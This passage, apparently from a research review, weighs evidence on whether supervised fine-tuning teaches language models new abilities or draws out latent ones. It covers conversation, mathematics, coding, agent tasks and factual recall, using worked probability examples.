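Conversation provides the strongest evidence that tuning draws out abilities a model already has. Training on thirty dialogues removed nearly all of LIMA's recorded failures in conversation, and three two-turn examples in a prompt improved an untuned Llama model's replies. In Laban and colleagues' tests, splitting an instruction across turns reduced reliability more than it reduced performance in the best runs, so the models could often do the task, but not consistently.

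This does not show that every conversational skill was present. Neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested dialogue, and no one sorted LIMA's conversational errors by type. Revising a text through several versions is still hard for extensively tuned models, so this skill may need more than examples of the format. Sampling LIMA's second reply many times would help show whether the model could sometimes write the story the user wanted.

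### Mathematics and coding

The evidence on mathematics is mixed. Reasoning errors keep falling once the layout is right, which is consistent with tuning teaching mathematical ability. But a few hundred bytes can more than double a strong base model's GSM8K score, and s1 improved greatly with 1,000 traces, many of which contained wrong answers. Pretraining probably supplies most of the mathematics, and tuning slowly helps the model use it more reliably.

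Model choice may explain part of the disagreement. Raghavendra and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues used models from 2025, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. If pretraining data came to include more worked mathematics, the same method would have to teach the older models more, whereas it could rely more on drawing out what the newer ones had already learned. Neither team ran both tests on the same models.

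We can't tell from the evidence whether weak coding comes from missing formats or missing abilities. Neither the error analysis nor the task-complexity experiments covered coding. On short functions, the way solutions are written has a large effect, which suggests that tuning draws out an ability the model already has. Models keep improving when trained on hundreds of thousands of contest problems, which better fits the view that tuning teaches new abilities, though the gains could also come from making a rarely used ability more reliable.

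Even several attempts per problem may not show whether a model has gained a new ability. In Pandia and colleagues' coding test, which allowed ten attempts, larger training sets still led to much higher scores. Training could produce such a gain by making the model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 5% per attempt, its chance of solving it within ten attempts rises from about 10% to 40%. Testing the base model with hundreds of attempts would show more clearly whether it could already solve the problems.

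### Agent tasks

Li and Liu expect that a model can't easily produce long plans or tool use through ordinary sampling, because it has to get through a series of unlikely steps. On their account, SFT can still get a model through these steps if the examples come from a stronger model or from successful use of tools. LIMI's 78 records of successful work with GPT-5 are examples of this kind.

A model can improve greatly on a long task without gaining a new ability. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only 8% of the time, assuming steps succeed independently and no error can be undone. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. If a few training examples prevent a common mistake, such as a badly formed command, the resulting improvement could therefore look like a new ability to plan.

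The studies of small agent datasets cannot show whether the models lacked formats or abilities. They started with models that were already assistants, and they reported more on whether tasks succeeded than on whether the starting model could have made each decision. Even the CodeArts team's ArkTS result is ambiguous, because learning which pattern the programming language forbids adds a fact, but the model may already have known how to write the rest of the app.

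### Factual recall

Examples about other facts cannot teach a model a fact it never stored, and this lack of knowledge is a separate problem from a missing format or skill. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* sorted test questions by how often the base model could recall the answer. After SFT on 1,920 examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answered fewer than 2% of the questions it had never got right before, and Llama-3-70B fewer than 4%.

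However, on questions that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly only occasionally (in up to a quarter of attempts), its score after SFT ranged from 16% to 40%, depending on how well it had known the facts in the training examples. As in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the choice of training facts affected how well the model could retrieve other facts it had learned in pretraining.
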